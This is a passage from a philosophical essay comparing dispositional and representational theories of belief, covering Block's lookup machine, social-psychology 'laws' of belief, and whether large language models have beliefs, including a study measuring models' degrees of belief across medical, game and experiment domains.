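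They also think that beliefs come in several formats. You can recognise a friend's face, but any description you gave would fit many other people, so what you know about her face can't all be in words. People also know what coffee smells like and what their native language sounds like, and can draw conclusions from this, such as that a speaker is foreign. This is plausible, and it means that a single belief box full of sentences is too simple. But the formats alone don't explain why Ben drove to the bridge. That depends on which of his mind's systems could use the information about the closure.

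Moore and Botterill then concede more than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do. They say that having a belief isn't always a yes-or-no matter, and that a person may have a representation that P without that settling whether she believes it. The representation might affect only one part of her mind, or be used only once in a lifetime, and they see no need for a rule about how much influence is enough. That is reasonable to say about Ben and Juliet. But if two people could have the same representation and only one of them believe that P, then belief depends on more than having the representation stored. It also depends on how widely the representation influences what the person does, thinks and feels, which is roughly what Schwitzgebel counts.

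Representationalists could also give up Discreteness without much loss. The inscription on an old gravestone can wear away until only some letters are legible, and it is still a real inscription. If memory works by strengthening connections between neurons, a stored name could fade in the same way.

### How literally to take storage

Schwitzgebel presents representationalists with a dilemma in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*. They might say that a person has a stored representation that there is beer in the fridge whenever she has the dispositions of someone who believes it. But then they agree with the dispositionalist and only use more misleading language. Or they might specify how the mind must store and retrieve beliefs, but the more detail they give, the more likely psychologists are to prove them wrong.

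Any interesting theory about the brain risks being wrong, so the risk isn't an objection. There is also a position between the two options, which is that a fairly small number of structures in Cynthia's brain carry information about the kitchen, and that she uses the same ones when she fetches a beer, answers a question about it and plans a shopping trip. This could easily have been false, because she might have had a separate mechanism for each task. But it doesn't require a structure for every sentence. Similarly, geneticists still believe in genes, though they don't look for a single gene for being tall, because human height depends on thousands of genetic variants that each make a tiny difference.

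Schwitzgebel would still define belief by the dispositions, but he admits that the scientific reasons to use "belief" for the stored items would be stronger if Mandelbaum were completely right about the mind's architecture. So far the evidence favours some stored structures that many different dispositions depend on, but gives little support to the idea that these structures correspond one by one to the beliefs we ascribe.

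### Are dispositions any easier to count?

Moore and Botterill answer Schwitzgebel with a similar complaint about his own theory. He says that to believe something is to match the stereotype for believing it, but they argue that most beliefs have no stereotype. Someone who believes that it is half past six in the morning may jump out of bed or go back to sleep, depending on whether she has a train to catch. She will do something else if she is on a motorway or a battlefield. Listing everything that people with this belief are disposed to do would be as hopeless as listing Cynthia's billion contents.

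Other beliefs have hardly any connection with what most people want. Moore and Botterill can think of only one thing that someone who believes Napoleon died on St Helena is disposed to do, which is to say so if somebody asks and she wants to be informative. They call this a "lamentably thin" stereotype.

That is too pessimistic, because Schwitzgebel also counts inferences and feelings. Someone with this belief would be puzzled by a plaque in Paris marking the room where Napoleon died. But we know to expect this only because we started from her belief. Moore and Botterill compare Schwitzgebel's method to specifying the distance between two places by how long various vehicles take to travel between them. With enough information about the vehicles and roads, one could work out the distance from the travel times. But the journeys take as long as they do partly because of the distance, and Moore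 and Botterill think people likewise have their dispositions partly because of what they believe.

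## What do dispositions leave unexplained?

The comparison with distance in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* leads to a general objection. If people's beliefs partly explain why they have their dispositions, it is hard to see how those beliefs could consist of the same dispositions.

### The sleep-inducing power of opium

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a sleep-inducing power, and they applaud. The joke is that he has only restated what he was asked to explain. If believing that there is beer in the fridge is being disposed to go there when one wants a beer, then "Cynthia went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it" may explain just as little.

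Even the doctor's answer is somewhat informative. Patients often took opium dissolved in alcohol, so someone who says the opium put a patient to sleep rules out alcohol and tiredness as the explanation. He can also predict that opium will work without alcohol. Explaining an action by a belief is more informative, because a belief has many manifestations. If Cynthia went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it, we can expect her to offer a guest one and to be surprised if she finds none. We couldn't have predicted this just from seeing her go, since she might have wanted milk.

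But this reply doesn't explain why the dispositions go together. Suppose Cynthia's roommate calls out that he has finished the beer. She stops being disposed to go to the fridge for a beer, to offer one to a guest, or to infer that there is beer in the house. All these dispositions would return if he said he was joking. If her belief is just the collection of these dispositions, it can't explain why they change together. A representationalist can say that they all depend on one stored item, which the roommate's remark changed.

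The dispositionalist can agree that a believer's dispositions depend on something in her brain and deny that this thing is the belief. Opium causes sleep because it contains morphine, which acts on certain receptors in the brain. Barbiturates also cause sleep but act mainly on different receptors, so having the power to cause sleep isn't the same as containing morphine. In his 2016 post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel considers a similar compromise. People may acquire the dispositions of a believer by manipulating representations, as the representationalist thinks. The two views would then disagree only about unusual or imaginary cases in which someone has the representations without the dispositions, or the reverse. He thinks this concedes too much, because nobody yet knows which structures the dispositions depend on.

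Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't think the base can be kept separate so easily. A disposition causes nothing by itself, since even a fragile glass breaks only when something happens to it. They think the real cause of Cynthia's trip must be some event together with the base of her disposition, and that this base is either neural or psychological. If it is neural, people who believe the same thing may share no type of brain state, and then there would be no useful generalizations about what their shared belief does. If it is psychological, the obvious candidates are representations. But then representations are part of the cause, and it becomes unclear what the dispositionalist is denying.

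The first half of this argument is weak. Glasses and china cups have different structures, but the generalization that fragile things break when dropped is still useful. The second half is stronger, but a dispositionalist needn't say that beliefs are parts of the mechanism that moves Cynthia's legs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves accept that someone's conscientiousness can help us understand why he has no credit card debt, although they don't think it is part of the mechanism that produces his behaviour. If beliefs explain in the same way, explanations that cite them can be correct and informative, even though they don't tell us how the brain produces the behaviour.

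A dispositionalist can mention a disposition's causal base in her definition, as long as she doesn't say what the base is like. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists could use Lewis's logical technique to escape the charge of circularity if they let their definitions refer to the causal bases of behavioural dispositions. He still rejects behaviourism, as the title indicates.

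### Minds that do nothing

In 1963 Hilary Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves not to wince, groan or cry out. His "super-super-spartans" don't even admit that they are in pain, and no longer have any disposition to show it. They are still in pain, so being in pain can't consist in being disposed to behave as people in pain do.

A similar example for belief is an imaginary sect whose members believe in a god who forbids them ever to reveal their belief by word or deed. They live exactly as their neighbours do, but pray silently at night. A behaviourist could say that they would reveal their belief if they stopped wanting to hide it, but this reply mentions a desire, which brings back the charge of circularity.

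Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", from his 1994 book *Mental Reality*, are harder for a behaviourist to explain. They are rooted to the ground. They see clouds gather, expect rain, hope for it and feel disappointed when it doesn't come. But they can't move or speak, and never could. They are built without any dispositions to behave.

Schwitzgebel replies that both the super-spartans and the weather watchers have the feelings and silent thoughts that go with their mental states, and that without these we would have no reason to credit them with those states. He adds that both have an excuse for not behaving as we would expect. The super-spartans have reasons to hide their pain, and the weather watchers can't act.

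The excuse works better for the super-spartans than for the weather watchers. We excuse a paralysed man for not fetching an umbrella because we know what he would do if he recovered. A weather watcher has nothing to recover from, and there may be no fact about what it would do if it had legs. A more convincing reason to say that it expects rain is that it would be surprised if the sky cleared, and would infer that the ground was about to get wet. Schwitzgebel's account allows this because it doesn't make any one disposition necessary for belief.

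So these cases are a problem for dispositionalists who count only behaviour. They are also a problem for interpretationists, because the weather watchers give an interpreter nothing to interpret. Either could reply that weather watchers are impossible, and could fairly ask what makes their attitude to rain a desire if it could never lead them to do anything. But if a weather watcher is glad when rain comes and miserable when it doesn't, most people would probably say it wants rain.

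### A machine that looks up its replies

In the opposite sort of case, the right behaviour occurs without the thought. Putnam's story has such a counterpart, in which people who feel no pain pretend perfectly that they do. An unintelligent person who pretends perfectly to be intelligent is harder to imagine, since keeping up the pretence would apparently require intelligence. But Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an unintelligent machine that could behave as if it were intelligent.

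His target was an improved version of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the answer "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore left out the judge and considered the view that a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. His machine has this capacity, and works as follows:

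1. Programmers consider every string of sentences that could be typed one after another in an hour. This is an enormous number of strings, but a finite one.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker's contributions make sense. To make the replies convincing, they might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. Somebody types a sentence, such as "Is there any beer left?" The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
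4. When the person types something else, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences in that order, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way for an hour.

The machine replies sensibly to anything anyone types, but it never works anything out. Block said that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good joke, that is because a programmer thought of the joke and stored it. Block compared it to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other.

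Nobody could build such a machine. Block supposes, rather arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. The number of possible strings is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

One can save space by storing a branching tree with a single reply to each thing that the person might say. If she types fifty of the hundred sentences, the number of stored replies is

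$$10^{15} + 10^{30} + \dots + 10^{750} \approx 10^{750}$$

The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, by a common estimate. The machine would need more replies than that by the sixth exchange. Even if the person had only a thousand remarks to choose from each time, the machine would need more than 10⁸⁰ replies by the twenty-seventh exchange, since 1000²⁷ is 10⁸¹.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, even in a universe with room for the tape. This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence this way, but not to someone who claims only that in our universe anything that can converse sensibly for an hour must be intelligent. The calculation gives some support to that claim, because it shows that a system of ordinary size can't hold such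 a conversation just by storing every possible one.

Gaps in the machine's knowledge don't show that it lacks intelligence. It can't tell you what that noise in the corridor was, and if the programmers finished last year, it won't know this morning's news. But Robinson Crusoe didn't know the news either, and he was intelligent. Block also extends the idea to robots. An intelligent creature might have eyes like film cameras, which deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of such series of a given length are possible, so programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each one. The robot would look up each movement as it walked to the fridge, found it empty and looked disappointed.

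Other critics would rule out the machine by requiring that an intelligent system avoid searches that grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that these critics concede his point, since their requirement makes intelligence depend partly on what goes on inside the system.

If Block is right, behaviour is not enough for belief. This counts against behaviourists and against interpretationists such as Dennett, since the best interpretation of the robot's behaviour would credit it with plenty of beliefs. It counts less clearly against Schwitzgebel, who can say that the robot presumably feels nothing and so lacks many of a believer's dispositions. But on his account, this lack of feeling is the only thing that disqualifies the robot. He also counts dispositions to draw inferences, but he hopes that we can ultimately characterise these in terms of behaviour and experience,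 and the robot behaves just as if it drew inferences. If each entry in its memory somehow came with a suitable feeling, Schwitzgebel would apparently have to say that the robot was a believer. Block could still object that it never works anything out.

Apart from feelings, the robot and Cynthia also differ in how their dispositions are connected. If you erased the robot's reply to one remark about beer, all its other replies would stay the same, because each has its own entry. When Cynthia hears that the beer is gone, her dispositions change together. A dispositionalist could therefore require that a believer's dispositions have a common basis, without saying what it has to be. This would be a small concession, because the basis needn't contain sentences or anything else that human brains contain. Block also denies that intelligent creatures must work as we do. He rules out only certain ways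 of working, such as looking everything up.

### Letting psychologists decide what belief is

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want to say much more about what goes on inside a believer. On their theory, a mental representation counts as a belief if it obeys the laws of how people acquire, store and change beliefs, which psychologists have to discover. Philosophers call this kind of view *psychofunctionalism*. Unlike Lewis's functionalism, it defines belief by a scientific theory rather than by what everybody already assumes.

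Some of their evidence concerns the form of people's thoughts. Suppose you have to take some cards out of a pack. You will be faster and make fewer mistakes if you're told to remove "the spades and clubs" than if you're told to remove "the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts", although these are the same cards. The representationalist can say that the second instruction gives you a representation with two negations, which take time to process. In another experiment, people read "if there is a 3, then there is an 8". When a 3 then appeared too briefly for them to notice it, they responded more quickly to an 8. Seeing an 8 didn't speed up their response to a 3, so a mere association between the numbers wouldn't explain the result.

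A dispositionalist can tell the two card sorters apart, since they would describe their task differently and say different things to themselves while sorting. But he can't explain why one of them is slower without describing how minds process negation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that once he brings in representations to explain this, he has given up his view. He can answer that he never claimed to explain the difference in speed. A theory of what a hot temper is isn't wrong just because it doesn't explain why adrenaline raises the heart rate.

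They also point out that beliefs are true or false, whereas a disposition such as fragility is neither. An account that only lists dispositions doesn't explain this difference. Stalnaker tried to explain it by asking in which possible worlds a person's actions would get her what she wants. Representationalists face a similar problem, because a symbol in the brain isn't true or false either until something gives it a meaning.

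Their most distinctive evidence comes from social psychology, where they find generalizations about belief that common sense would not have predicted.

### Three proposed laws

The first is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. When people notice a conflict among their beliefs, especially one that makes them look bad, they feel uncomfortable and change whichever belief is easiest to change. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as giving each of 48 pegs a quarter turn and then starting again. They then paid some of the students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating, with twenty students in each group, was −0.45 for those who hadn't lied, −0.05 for those who had lied for $20, and +1.35 for those who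 had lied for $1. According to the theory, $20 was a good enough reason to tell a harmless lie, but a student who had lied for $1 could think well of himself only if he came to believe that what he had said was true.

Later experimenters usually asked people to write an essay for a policy they opposed, and told only some that they were free to refuse. The theory predicts that those who feel free to refuse will change their minds more. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a test of this in 39 laboratories, with 4,898 participants. Compared with people who wrote about something neutral, people who wrote against their own view moved towards the view they had defended. But feeling free to refuse made no significant difference. Perhaps people had simply persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments.

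Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite experiments in which people rank a dozen albums, choose between two that they ranked about equally, and later rank the one they chose higher. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. A first ranking measures preferences imperfectly, so the choice may reveal that a person liked one album better all along. A 2021 review of experiments designed to avoid this problem still found an effect, so the theory probably has some truth to it, though less than the textbooks suggest.

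The second proposed law is that people automatically believe whatever they read or hear, and need a further effort to reject it. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues tested this in 1993. Participants read reports of two crimes, knowing that true statements were in black and false ones in red, and then recommended a prison sentence. The false statements made the crime sound worse for some participants and milder for others. Participants who could concentrate on the reports recommended about seven years when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about six when they made it sound milder. Participants who had to look out for certain digits while reading recommended about eleven years in the first case and about six in the second.

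Gilbert took this to show that the distracted participants had believed the false statements and lacked the attention to reject them. But they might have forgotten which statements were red without ever having believed them. Later results are mixed. In 2005 Uri Hasson and colleagues found no such effect of distraction for statements that are informative when false, such as that somebody owns a television. In 2018 Myrto Pantazi and colleagues found that false statements in crime reports influenced people even when nothing distracted them. This suggests that people find it hard to ignore what they know is false, but not that distraction stops them from rejecting it.

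The third proposed law is that people deeply committed to a belief come to hold it more strongly when they meet strong evidence against it. It is the most surprising of the proposed laws and has held up worst. The classic source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Festinger and two colleagues described a small group who expected a flood on 21 December 1954 and hoped that flying saucers would rescue them. According to the book, when no flood came, the members began eagerly seeking publicity. In 2025 Thomas Kelly argued from newly opened archives that the group had been looking for converts before the date, that it soon broke up, and that the researchers had interfered in its affairs. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) looked for the same effect in politics by correcting mistaken claims on 52 topics, with more than 10,000 participants. They found no topic on which a correction reliably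 made people believe the claim more.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that a rejected claim can become more convincing as people forget where they heard it. They ask how a disposition could grow stronger over time without being exercised. But ordinary dispositions can do this too. A rubber band left untouched in a drawer for ten years becomes more liable to snap.

None of these results refutes their theory, because they define belief as whatever obeys the true laws, whether or not they are the ones on this list. But they offered the list to show that such a theory was already partly worked out, and the list is less impressive now than when they published it in 2018.

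### The reply from other minds

The laws wouldn't refute dispositionalism even if they were all correct. A tendency to feel uncomfortable when the evidence is against you, and to change your mind in the easiest way, is a disposition. In his 2022 post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel allows that scientists might construct the dispositional profile that defines belief, instead of taking it from everyday psychology. He could add tendencies like these to the profile and still deny that their cause matters.

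Schwitzgebel's more basic reply is that such laws are about human beings. He doesn't object to studying how human minds work, but thinks this yields a science of humans, or perhaps of mammals, and not an account of belief as such. He thinks most of us would credit an alien like Rudolfo, the tax lawyer, with beliefs however differently its mind worked from ours. He also imagines the reverse, a creature whose mind is built as much like ours as possible, but which isn't disposed to avoid plaid dungarees, criticise them or dislike them. We would say it doesn't believe they are hideous.

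Block, who opposes behaviourism, tells a story like Rudolfo's, but about Martians. We trade with them, enjoy their films and write for their journals, and then psychologists on both planets discover that our minds work quite differently from theirs. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent, and it would be just as chauvinistic to conclude that they have no beliefs.

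The three laws make the problem worse because they describe human failings. Suppose the Martians accept nothing until they have checked it, calmly give up any opinion when the evidence is against it, and never lie to themselves to feel better. If a state has to follow these laws to be a belief, the Martians have no beliefs, which is a strange conclusion about creatures who form opinions better than we do.

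Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the laws determine what belief is only in human beings, and that Martians have a different but related state. Or they could say that only a few very general laws matter, such as those about inference, which careful Martians obey too. If they give the first answer, they must explain what makes the two states related, and the natural answer is that both lead their owners to act and reason as if something were true. If they give the second, they can no longer use most of the evidence from social psychology to show what belief is, although they can still use the experiments on negation and inference.

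Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mean to answer both the architectural question about belief and the constitutive one, so we can't neatly assign them the first question and Schwitzgebel the second. Facts about structure also matter to Schwitzgebel, who wrote in 2016 that he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists ever found the one structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

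Some of the dispute would remain even if psychologists knew everything about the human mind. Suppose a brain injury has cut off part of your memory. Your friend Konstantin's name is still stored there, but you can't recall or recognise it, and it no longer affects anything you do, think or feel. Both sides could accept the same scans and test results and still disagree about what you believe. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who say that what is stored is literally believed, would have to say that you still believe his name is Konstantin, and Schwitzgebel would say that you don't. In 2002 Schwitzgebel compared asking which account of belief is *really* true to asking whether an ace is really the highest card, whatever game one is playing. A psychologist who studies how memories survive injury has a reason to side with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, but Konstantin would side with Schwitzgebel if he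 met you in the street and you didn't know his name.

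## Do language models have the dispositions of a believer?

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. If you ask such a model for the capital of France, it outputs "Paris". If you ask how to get from Marseille to the French capital, it gives directions to Paris. A representationalist would want to know what happens inside the network before deciding whether the model believes that Paris is the capital, while a dispositionalist can begin with what it would output in these and many other conversations.

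### Belief with an asterisk

On Schwitzgebel's account, believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain feelings and silent thoughts, so a model fully believes something only if it is conscious. He expects people to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time. Meanwhile they will need to tell each other what a model or a robot is likely to do, and words like "thinks" and "knows" are the handiest way to do it. He therefore introduces the term "belief*" for a state that requires only the right dispositions to behave, plus dispositions to draw inferences that we can characterise in terms of behaviour. A language model believes* that P if it meets roughly these conditions:

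1. When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently outputs P or something to the same effect.
2. It frequently outputs P, or text that fits with P, when P is relevant to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies P or professes ignorance about it, and the same goes for whatever follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs*.
4. When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
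5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

Words like "frequently" and "fairly" are deliberately vague, because a description of a hot-tempered person is vague in the same way. The conditions also concern only text. Someone who thinks belief requires a disposition to move about in the world would say that a text-only model could never believe anything, though a robot might.

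In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that language models did not generally meet the conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes chose waffles over eggs, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes refused to choose. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one reply the model answered iron, worked out that the element had atomic number 27, repeated that this was iron, then listed cobalt as number 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He allowed that such models probably had beliefs* about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

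The waffle example is weak evidence, since plenty of people have no settled view about waffles and eggs either. The reply about manganese is better evidence, because it contradicts itself within a few lines. But developers have since replaced both models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Terra, and found that the strongest gave answers that fitted together closely across many questions about the same case. These results show that Schwitzgebel's general verdict is out of date, though they don't overturn his verdict on the periodic table, which the study didn't ask about.

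Schwitzgebel expects people to call belief* "belief" in ordinary speech, without the asterisk. For example, a nursing home robot might leave a patient's pills in the second drawer, and somebody might move them overnight. If the robot goes to that drawer in the morning, finds it empty, and asks whether anyone has moved the pills, everyone will say that it thought they were in the drawer. If people talk this way for long enough, "belief" may come to mean belief*, and they will need other words to argue about whether robots are conscious.

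### Quasi-belief

The philosopher David Chalmers has introduced a similar term, "quasi-belief". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) quotes his definition, on which a system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes that P. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only stipulating what a new word means, so people who reject interpretationism can accept his definition too. It leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a real belief. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that finding quasi-beliefs is only a starting point for anyone who thinks belief requires more than interpretable behaviour.

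Chalmers admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat, for example, quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* argues that the notion is therefore not much use, because Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist from the 1960s would quasi-desire to know more about its patients, and that program surely differs in kind from a modern language model.

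The notion of quasi-belief can capture much of the large difference between Weizenbaum's program and a modern language model. Crediting Weizenbaum's program with the belief that your father is afraid of everybody barely helps us predict what it will output next. If you tell a modern model the same thing and we credit it with that belief, we can predict that it will advise you against throwing him a surprise party. So systems can differ in how many quasi-beliefs they have and in how useful those quasi-beliefs are for prediction. A programmer who wants to know which commands a model will use can ask whether it quasi-believes that it is writing for Linux or for Windows, without first settling what belief is.

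### How the verdict depends on the theory

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask what the main theories of belief imply about language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with files in which they record observations, goals and plans. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put a group of such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a "memory stream", a growing list of sentences about what it had observed. The program selected the relevant and important sentences and passed them to the language model, which wrote a plan for the day. One agent started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do at the party, and worked their answers into its plans.

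If belief requires only dispositions to behave and draw inferences, as Stalnaker and Marcus thought, this agent has beliefs. It tends to act in ways that would bring about a successful party if the world were as its memory stream describes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that, on some views of this kind, much simpler programs that produce no language would also have beliefs if they respond to changes around them in ways that promote their goals.

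Interpretationism leads to the same conclusion. Unless we credit the agent with wanting to hold a party, we are left with a long list of unconnected conversations. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) makes a similar argument about language models themselves, that when a model makes up a name and uses it to refer to something, this is easier to explain by the model's beliefs and intentions than by the details of its implementation. The paper concludes that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become more confident that models have beliefs. That is correct, but the increase may be small. Someone who thinks that interpretationism has a one in ten chance of being true, and that no model has beliefs if interpretationism is false, can't give more than a one in ten chance that models have beliefs.

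On Schwitzgebel's own theory, if the agent isn't conscious, it has one important part of a believer's profile but lacks another, so it is at best an in-between case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs while still being unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that most of us would assume the aliens were conscious, and that anyone who really suspended judgment might mean only that they had beliefs in a purely behavioural sense. He admits that intuitions differ about creatures that behave just as we do but feel nothing, and he has no strong objection to someone who prefers the behavioural notion for practical reasons. The dispute is then mostly about which of two similar patterns should be called "belief".

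Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a surprising choice on the dispositionalist's behalf when they say that the best candidate for the agent's state of believing that P is having a sentence with that content in its memory stream. This treats the belief as an item in a file, but for a dispositionalist the file is more like a record of the agent's beliefs than the beliefs themselves. A sentence that the program never retrieves makes no difference to what the agent does, so a dispositionalist shouldn't count it as a belief. And the agent would say that Paris is in France because of its underlying language model, even if no sentence in the file mentions Paris.

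### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether crediting a model with a belief helps an observer predict what the model will do. They used yes-or-no questions that the model couldn't answer with certainty, with 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the model read a description of a patient from an American health survey, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a transcript of Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment, and the question was which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

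For each case they asked for 16 outputs. Three were estimates of probability, given as a number, as a choice between five ranges, and as a choice on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Thirteen were decisions. For the kidney patients, one question just asked whether to screen the patient. The other twelve described the decision in three ways, with four versions of each:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least *t*.
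- Accept or decline a bet that gains *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs *r* times as much as screening a healthy one.

If *t* = 1/(*r* + 1), someone who cares only about expected points should give the same answer to all three. For instance, a bet that gains 9 points is worth accepting if the probability of disease is above 10%. The gain was 2, 4, 9 or 19 points, depending on the version, which corresponds to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

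Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. If *p* is the probability that the model decides to act, for example by screening the patient, their main equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The fraction *z*/(1 − *z*) gives the odds, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The equation makes the log-odds of acting a straight-line function of the log-odds of *z*. Each question has its own α and β, which stay the same for every patient, and β must be positive, so a higher *z* always makes the model more likely to act. Restrictions like these are essential because a number with enough decimal places could encode any 16 answers if the researchers could choose any decoding rule.

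They estimated α and β from some of the cases. For each case they had set aside, they inferred *z* from the three probability estimates and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, or inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the estimates.

Suppose that a model accepts the bets on a certain patient that gain 19 and 9 points, and declines those that gain 4 and 2. Its degree of belief that he has the disease is then probably between 10% and 20%. Let us say that *z* is 15%. We now want to predict whether it will screen him if we tell it that missing a sick patient costs nine times as much as screening a healthy one. Smolin and Wilder used a second version of the equation for predictions of this kind, in which all three descriptions share the same α and β and only the threshold *t* varies:

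$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}\right]$$

Let α be 0 and β be 4. The odds of 15% are about 0.176 and those of the 10% threshold about 0.111, a ratio of 1.59. Multiplying by β in the equation amounts to raising this ratio to the fourth power, which gives odds of acting of about 6.4, or a probability of 86%. If missing a sick patient is only four times as bad as screening a healthy one, the threshold is 20%, and the probability that the model screens the patient falls from 86% to 20%. For a less consistent model with β = 0.5, the two probabilities would be 56% and 46%, so knowing *z* would hardly help us predict what it does.

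The most capable models behaved much more like the first model in this example. In all three domains, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Scores broadly rose with a model's general ability, and less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing curves in place of straight lines, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

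The harder tests used the second equation. The researchers fitted it to two of the three ways of describing a decision and predicted answers to the third, did the same with the three domains, or did both at once. For the most capable models, the rankings remained nearly perfect and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions became much less accurate for weaker models, which were also more affected by wording. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other words, but this difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, a single question asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

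### What a single number can show

This applies Ramsey's idea to a machine, measuring the model's degree of belief by how far it is prepared to act. Ramsey had to work out what people want as well as what they believe, but Smolin and Wilder tell the model what to aim at and can check that it follows the instruction by varying the stakes. So a strange combination of beliefs and desires, like Cynthia's wish to get wet and her belief that umbrellas attract rain, is less of a worry, at least for models that follow the prompt.

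The main limit, which Smolin and Wilder state themselves, is that a sceptic can accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The results would satisfy an interpretationist about this range of questions, but they give no evidence of feelings, and Block's lookup machine could pass the test too. A hospital calculator that worked out each patient's risk from a formula and compared it with whatever threshold you typed in would also get a perfect score in the medical domain. Unlike the calculator, a single strong model handles kidneys, party games and experiments, and it works from ordinary prose. But all the tasks were one-off decisions about a yes-or-no question, and Smolin and Wilder say that other kinds of task still need testing.

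The models may also not have had the belief before they were asked, since the prompts told them to reason before answering. Someone who works out that 17 × 19 is 323 didn't necessarily believe it beforehand. Likewise, a model that works out a patient's risk afresh each time may be disposed only to *form* a belief.

In another of their experiments, two less capable models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain and gave a probability five times after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So the estimate was partly settled before the reasoning began and partly a result of it. Like many doctors, these models seem to have had at most a rough opinion about the patient before thinking the case over.

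### Answers that change with the prompt

*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that a single instruction can overturn a model's quasi-beliefs. If you tell the model to play a villain, they "invert instantly". If you tell it to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, hardly anything remains of the helpful assistant. A state that one sentence can reverse looks more like a prediction about what fits the context than like a belief.

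Chalmers thinks a core of consistency is enough for a model to have many quasi-beliefs, even if it has none on subjects where its answers are inconsistent. The dispositionalist can add that some exceptions are excusable, like Cynthia's silence about the beer when a gunman threatens her. But we excuse her because we know why she is silent, and we need a similar reason to excuse a model.

One way to find a reason is to look at what stays the same when a model plays a character. A model playing a villain who wants to blow up the French parliament will presumably still have his henchmen meet in Paris. Its statements about right and wrong and its apparent goals have reversed, but the villain's plans depend on the same geography as the assistant's advice. If so, the instruction to play him has changed much less of the model's dispositional profile than it first seems. A model playing a medieval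 astronomer is a harder case. It may put the earth at the centre of the universe in everything it writes, including its calculations, in which case nothing it writes in character depends on the sun being there.

### Playing a part

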